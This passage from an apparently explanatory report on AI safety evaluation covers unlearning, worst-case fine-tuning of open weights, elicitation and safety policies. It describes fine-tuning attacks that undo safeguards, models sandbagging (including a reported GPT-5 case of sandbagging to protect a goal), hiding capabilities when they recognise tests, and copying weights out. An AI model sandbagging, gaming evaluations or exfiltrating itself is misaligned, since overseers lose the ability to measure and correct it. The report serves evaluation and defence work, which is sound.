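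GRAM can either mask a capability or remove it, depending on what the developer does with the module. If the developer only switches the module off for some customers, the capability is masked, and Roland and colleagues could restore it just by turning the module back up. If the developer deletes the module before publishing the weights, the capability is removed, and a thief has no module to turn on. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the capability would stay separate from the rest of the model after later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

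Two papers from October 2026 extend the approach. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* moves hazardous knowledge into removable "experts", the specialised sub-networks that many large models use. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* applies routing to behaviour that a model learns during reinforcement learning. Its models have up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and up to 32 billion in ordinary fine-tuning, while the largest in earlier work had 5 billion.

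### Copying the behaviour into fresh weights

The random network had learned to act like the oracle without acquiring the hidden capability, and Lee and colleagues turned this result into a method for developers who have no oracle. The developer first applies the usual shallow unlearning, then trains a new network, starting from random weights, to copy the unlearned model's outputs (distillation). The new network learns what the unlearned model still does, but little or nothing of what that model could do but no longer shows.

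In the language and arithmetic experiments, the copies relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The initial unlearning has to be good, though. In the arithmetic experiment, the copy of the RMU model was less resistant to relearning than the copy of the MaxEnt model. RMU had left the original model with 62 percent accuracy on the problems it should still solve and 6.8 percent on those it should not, compared with 80 and 1.3 percent for MaxEnt.

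Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They mix the unlearned weights with random noise:

*θ*_new = (1 − *α*) *θ*_unlearned + *α* *β* *N*,

where *N* is the noise, *β* sets its size, and *α* runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing of the old weights left). They then train the damaged network to copy the unlearned one. More damage costs more to repair and makes relearning slower. They score the result on a scale from the unlearned model, at 0, to the filtered one, at 1. In the invented example above, a treated model that scored 40 percent after 100 examples would get (40 − 64) / (32 − 64), or 0.75.

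At its strongest setting, the method worked as well as filtering while using 60 to 80 percent of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data. Results were weaker on a real pretrained model, Gemma-2-2B. The method slowed relearning but lowered general knowledge scores by 4.88 percent, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to too little repair, since they used only 0.015 percent as much text as the model's original training. A company with the full data could test that explanation, and many companies already distil their models to make them cheaper to run.

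### Training weights to resist retraining

A developer can also leave the old weights in place and try to make the retraining fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) introduces a method called TAR, which repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves as little as possible. The paper describes TAR as the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks tested.

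Later tests were less favourable. In Che and colleagues' comparison, TAR resisted most retraining. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its score on the biology questions by more than 10 points, and the most effective attack of any kind raised it to 36 percent. But the model had lost most of its ability to converse, scoring 0.12 on a test of open-ended answers, compared with 0.78 for the original. Deeb and Roger note that TAR is vulnerable to fine-tuning that trains only a small set of parameters, as the TAR paper had already shown. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments because it needed a lot of compute and was delicate.

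A related method, RepNoise, adds noise to the model's internal representation of harmful material. Deeb and Roger tried many training settings and recovered as much from a RepNoise model as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

These methods are the closest real models come to a reverse-cycle fink. Slow relearning may show only that the developer anticipated this retraining method, so the relearning test is least reliable for models trained to pass it. A tester should vary the method of retraining as well as its length.

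The table classes each result by the best available tests.

| Treatment | What retraining showed | Class |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, NPO, circuit breaking | Most of the knowledge returns after very little training | Mask |
| TAR | Slow relearning under many attacks, but not all; general ability badly damaged | Close to a fink |
| RepNoise | Full recovery after a search for good settings | Mask |
| Filtered pretraining data | Slow relearning, with no sign of hidden knowledge | Never acquired, so equivalent to removal |
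| Gradient masking, or GRAM with the module deleted | About the same as filtering, in small models | Removal |
| GRAM with the module switched off | Switching it on restores the capability | Mask |
| Distillation into random weights | Close to filtering when the first unlearning was good | Removal, sometimes partial |
| Distillation into partly damaged weights | Between unlearning and filtering | Partial removal |

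### What a model can still do after removal

A model that never learned a fact can still use it once someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Their models trained on filtered data did well when the abstract was in the prompt, as it might be if the model could search the web. Adding circuit breaking made the models fail even with the abstract in the prompt, so it masks a capability that filtering leaves intact. But no defence they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

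This matters less when the facts are easy to find because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, an attacker who can search for a document could also read it without the model. The model helps an attacker more when the material is hard to understand, or when the attacker has many documents and doesn't know how to combine them. A company that keeps its weights private could even benefit from the weakness by giving trusted scientists a database of the missing facts and keeping it from everyone else.

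A model can also use general skill to reconstruct specific knowledge. A model that was never trained on a particular synthesis may work it out from ordinary chemistry, and filtering out that synthesis would not prevent this. A model that matches the control may therefore still be unsafe, because the control may also learn the subject with little training. This is harder to judge in larger models. Roland and colleagues found that the gap between filtered and ordinary models widens with size, which is encouraging, but they compare each filtered model with an ordinary one of the same size. A large filtered model could fall further behind its counterpart and still be more capable in virology than a small one.

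Removing a capability more thoroughly makes the model worse at neighbouring subjects. When Shilov and colleagues filtered only biology articles out of the training data, their model also got worse at medicine, chemistry and earth science, although the data still included everything Wikipedia had on those subjects. Roland and colleagues expect that no method may be able to separate a dangerous capability from a useful one if the two overlap heavily. Keeping general virology in a model so that it can help with vaccines also makes the dangerous parts of the subject easier to relearn.

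## Choosing the test that a safety decision needs

A model can be safe to offer through a website but unsafe to publish, because publishing the weights lets anyone retrain the model. Before choosing a test, a developer has to know who will have access to the model and what they can change.

When a developer hosts a model on its own servers, customers can write prompts and connect tools, but they can't alter the weights unless the service lets them fine-tune a copy. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't filter requests or take the model back. When a company uses a model internally as an agent, with access to code and training runs, the main worry is what the model might do without being asked.

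| Setting | Capability claim that matters | Tendency claim that matters | Evidence that would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, fixed weights | What users could get from it with prompts and tools | How often it helps with harm, in ordinary use and under attack | Tests of a helpful-only version; if it can do the task, attacks on the full product |
| Hosted, with customer fine-tuning | What it could do after any training the service accepts | Whether refusals survive that training | The same tests, repeated after fine-tuning through the service |
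| Open weights | What a skilled and well-funded attacker could train it to do | For deliberate misuse, almost none; for other users, its behaviour after harmless fine-tuning | Worst-case fine-tuning, with a margin for better methods |
| Agents inside a company | Whether it could do serious damage unnoticed | Whether it would, including in rare situations | Capability tests after training against sandbagging; tests in realistic work; records of real use |

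For a hosted model, the helpful-only version is the right one to test first. If it can't do the dangerous task even with good tools, the developer can stop testing. If it can, the decision depends on refusals and filters, which need their own tests. Fine-tuning by customers can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it, as 100 harmless examples did in Guo and colleagues' experiment. The developer can at least inspect the training data and test the fine-tuned model before the customer uses it.

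When a model's weights are open, it matters much less whether fine-tuning reveals a capability or teaches it, because an attacker can use the capability either way. The developer needs to know how much work the weights would save that attacker, compared with starting from another model or from no model.

### What people could get out of a model, and what a deployment could set off in it

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most that people could achieve by prompting, equipping or retraining a model. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates the most that the model might do if real use triggered dangerous behaviour that the tests had not. Both use a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous as the person or thing the developer can't test.

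A red team stands in for human attackers. The estimate holds if the team has at least as much skill and labour as the attackers it represents. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the lone terrorists likely to try an attack and are more skilled on average. Both groups can read the same published research, so the team should keep its advantage as methods improve.

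The estimate also assumes that the deployment stays the same. New scaffolds and training methods can make an old model more dangerous, so the developer has to repeat the test from time to time. Retesting works while the weights are secure on the developer's own servers, because the developer can still respond to a worrying result. For published weights, the developer has to forecast improvements in methods instead, because no red team can match the entire research community, including people who will invent better methods next year.

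A developer can partly check whether its red team is good enough by comparing its findings with those of outside attackers. In 2026, Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with the participants in its bug bounties, who earn rewards for getting past its biological-weapons classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met its goal of matching or exceeding what those participants found collectively. This is good evidence about attackers like these participants, but weaker evidence about a state's intelligence service, which has more resources and wouldn't report its successes.

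For the model itself, the stand-in is a version of the model that the developer has pushed to perform as well as it can. Suppose an agent writes mediocre exploits in every test but would write excellent ones if it detected that it was working on its own successor. The tests can't reproduce that situation exactly, so the developer tries to remove whatever suppresses the agent's performance.

One way is to prompt a helpful-only version of the model. The developer has to list the ways the model might underperform, argue that helpful-only training would have removed most of them, and show that the rest are unlikely. This works best for a general aversion to harmful tasks, because if the training includes some dangerous tasks, the aversion will show up there and the training can remove it. It works worst when the model sandbags only on a few crucial tests.

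Redwood Research points out that a model that sandbags on only a few tasks will have a suspicious gap in its scores, while ordinary training is more likely to correct one that sandbags on many. But testers can recognize a gap as suspicious only if they know roughly what score to expect, and they may not know this for an unusual skill, such as a model's ability to manipulate its own internal signals. When Redwood Research wrote this analysis, it also thought models weren't yet capable of targeted sandbagging. That is harder to assume now that Apollo Research has found that GPT-5 sandbagged to protect a long-term goal.

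The alternative is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. This assumes that the model underperforms during training as well as in the test, that the training signal penalises underperformance, and that the penalty is enough to change the model's behaviour. The second assumption fails if the model can do better work than the graders can recognise. Taylor and colleagues provide some support for the third, since one demonstration was enough to change the behaviour of both their sandbagging models. However, both came from the same base model, and all the tests had clear right answers.

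### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before deciding whether to publish the larger model, OpenAI trained it to be as dangerous as possible, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Developers of earlier open-weight models had often estimated the danger from how often the model refused harmful requests, which measures only the version they release.

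OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test of whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means the model can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The test also examined whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

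Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its general scores. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it in a terminal on 264 hacking puzzles and blocked websites that held the solutions.

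They compared the result with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below "High", and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology they used a helpful-only version of o3, to approximate what an attacker could get from o3 with jailbreaks.

The released model refused every question in one long-form set about creating biological threats, so it scored zero. After the training, it scored above the human expert baseline on that set. It still fell short of the experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model with browsing.

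Training barely improved the model's hacking. On simulated computer networks, no model, including o3, succeeded without hints. The failures came mostly from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early, which more hacking practice didn't fix. Repeated attempts would help an attacker more than this training. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would solve 75 percent of the professional-level puzzles if given 367 tries at each. That many tries might be practical for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but probably not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

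OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached "High" in either area, and the company published the weights. As an estimate of what attackers could do at the time, this is strong evidence, because few of them had training methods as good as OpenAI's. The study also has several weaknesses, most of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge:

- **The bound on gpt-oss may be too low.** The training data was small, the scaffolds were simple, and nobody tried restoring the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.
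- **The comparison with other open models was uneven.** The researchers didn't fine-tune the rivals. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in biology, and the finding that another open model was already at or near its level on most tests comes from comparing the version *without* the harmful training. Fine-tuning every model would have been fairer, and would probably have narrowed gpt-oss's lead.
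- **Small steps add up.** A series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking like a significant advance. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well as the risk a release adds.

The result is also specific to the methods available in August 2025. People with better methods can still use the weights, and OpenAI can't withdraw them if a later test has a worse result.

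### What the rules and company policies ask for

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026.

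The Code treats a model's capabilities and propensities as separate sources of risk. The capabilities it lists include offensive hacking, evading human oversight and automating AI research. The propensities include using capabilities harmfully, resisting changes to the model's goals and colluding with other AI systems. A separate list covers the model's circumstances, such as its access to tools, how the company releases it and how easily attackers could remove its guardrails.

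Signatories to the Code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and sandbagging. Their testers must match the elicitation abilities of likely misusers, which amounts to human-bounding elicitation, and must also match the tools and scaffolds that the model's expected users will have. Testers should get access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. If a company's case for releasing a model depends on a safeguard, it must test that safeguard in proportion to that reliance, including against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks.

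The Code is less clear about how to elicit a propensity. It defines elicitation as work that enhances a model's capabilities, propensities and effects to measure the full range that someone could attain. This makes sense for capabilities, where the best performance matters, but for propensities it yields only the worst behaviour anyone can provoke. An evaluator also needs the response curve.

Companies' safety policies mostly start from capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such policies and describes commitments to test whether models are approaching capability thresholds, such as being able to help develop biological weapons.

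Anthropic's rules on elicitation have become less specific. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's first policy called for spending 1 percent of computing power on elicitation and keeping a sixfold safety buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these with a general requirement to match the likely efforts of attackers. Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, has no detailed elicitation procedure. It commits the company to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, and to publish evidence about its models' capabilities and behaviour every three to six months. Flexibility is useful because a fixed procedure can quickly become outdated, but it also makes poor elicitation harder for outsiders to spot. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its evaluations under the first policy lacked basic techniques, such as letting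 the model reason step by step.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists the other two frameworks as of November 2025 in *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). OpenAI's was version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. Besides testing a helpful-only version of a model, OpenAI commits to add fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights, as it did with gpt-oss. Google DeepMind's was version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, which aims to give models scaffolding similar to what users will probably build. Either framework may have been updated since.

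Companies' practices can also differ from their promises. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares companies' published practice with the Code. Its examples include flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in hacking tests, and giving a model five attempts at questions about weapons.

These company policies are voluntary, but California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic publishes that framework separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary.

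### How the two kinds of evidence combine

A harmful act by a model requires an attempt, enough capability for the attempt to succeed, and safeguards that fail to stop it. As a rough estimate,

expected harmful acts = uses × rate of attempts × success rate per attempt × share that safeguards miss.

Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one use in 1,000, and safeguards miss a tenth of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. If half of the attempts would succeed without safeguards, the expected number of harmful acts in a million uses is 50. If only one attempt in 10,000 would succeed, the expected number is 0.01. A developer with good evidence that the capability is absent can therefore tolerate great uncertainty about the tendency. When the capability is present, safety depends on the tendency and the safeguards, so the developer needs precise evidence about both.

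Anthropic's policy follows this logic for sabotage by AI agents. Anthropic expects that a developer may at first argue for safety mainly from what its models can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer should draw on some combination of limits on what agents may access, monitoring, evidence that the agents couldn't carry out sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that they have no tendency to deceive or sabotage.

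Showing that a tendency is rare takes very many tests. Suppose a model completes 3,000 test runs without a bad act. If its true rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 0.001, so at 95 percent confidence the tester can rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. In general, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs when all of them are clean.

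| Runs without a bad act | Highest rate not excluded | Acts in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But a developer would need about three million runs without the act to rule out a rate above one in a million uses. A thousand insults in a million uses might be tolerable, but even one attempt to copy the model's weights to an outside server could be too many.

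The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand variations on one scenario would satisfy neither condition.

Capability tests have an advantage here because testers can make a task easier than it would be in reality. If a model fails to break into a simulated network even with hints, it will probably also fail without them. Tests of tendencies rarely allow this kind of inference, since testers often don't know which conditions make the behaviour most likely. In *PropensityBench*, two models that behaved almost identically without pressure behaved very differently under pressure.

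### Where each kind of evidence fails

The most serious objection to relying on tendencies is that the dangerous behaviour may occur only in situations that no test contains. An agent might behave well in every simulated company and then act differently when it has a real opportunity to influence how its successor is trained. Repeating the same kinds of tests would not reveal this. A backdoor is the extreme case, but a model that can tell tests from real use could behave the same way without one.

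Developers can reduce this problem by learning from real use. If the first harmful acts are small and reversible, the developer can notice them and withdraw or retrain a hosted model before the harm adds up. This doesn't work for published weights, or for an act that does irreversible damage the first time. So where the harm would be severe and permanent, the developer needs not only a low measured rate but also safeguards that would work if the model attempted the act.

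Relying on incapacity has a different weakness. The evidence always comes from a search that found nothing, and a better search, a new tool or the next model can overturn that result. Incapacity is already becoming harder to establish in one area. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. As models improve, fewer safety decisions can rest on what they are unable to do, and those that still can will tend to concern the most difficult tasks, which are also the hardest to test.

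Both kinds of evidence are worth using despite these objections. A developer can rely on a model's incapacity while the evidence for it is good, and start measuring tendencies well before that evidence weakens, since building a realistic set of tests takes time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) already combines both kinds of evidence for agents used inside the company. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely, and that the expected harm from misalignment limited to particular contexts is low. It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

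These arguments support one another only if they don't fail for the same reason. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. Such a model could hide a capability in one test and behave unusually well in another, so a mistake about evaluation awareness could undermine both kinds of evidence. A developer who combines them should therefore ask which assumptions they share, and give the most weight to evidence that doesn't depend on the model being unaware of the test. Limits on an agent's access provide such evidence, because they restrict the damage it can do whether or not it knows it is being watched.
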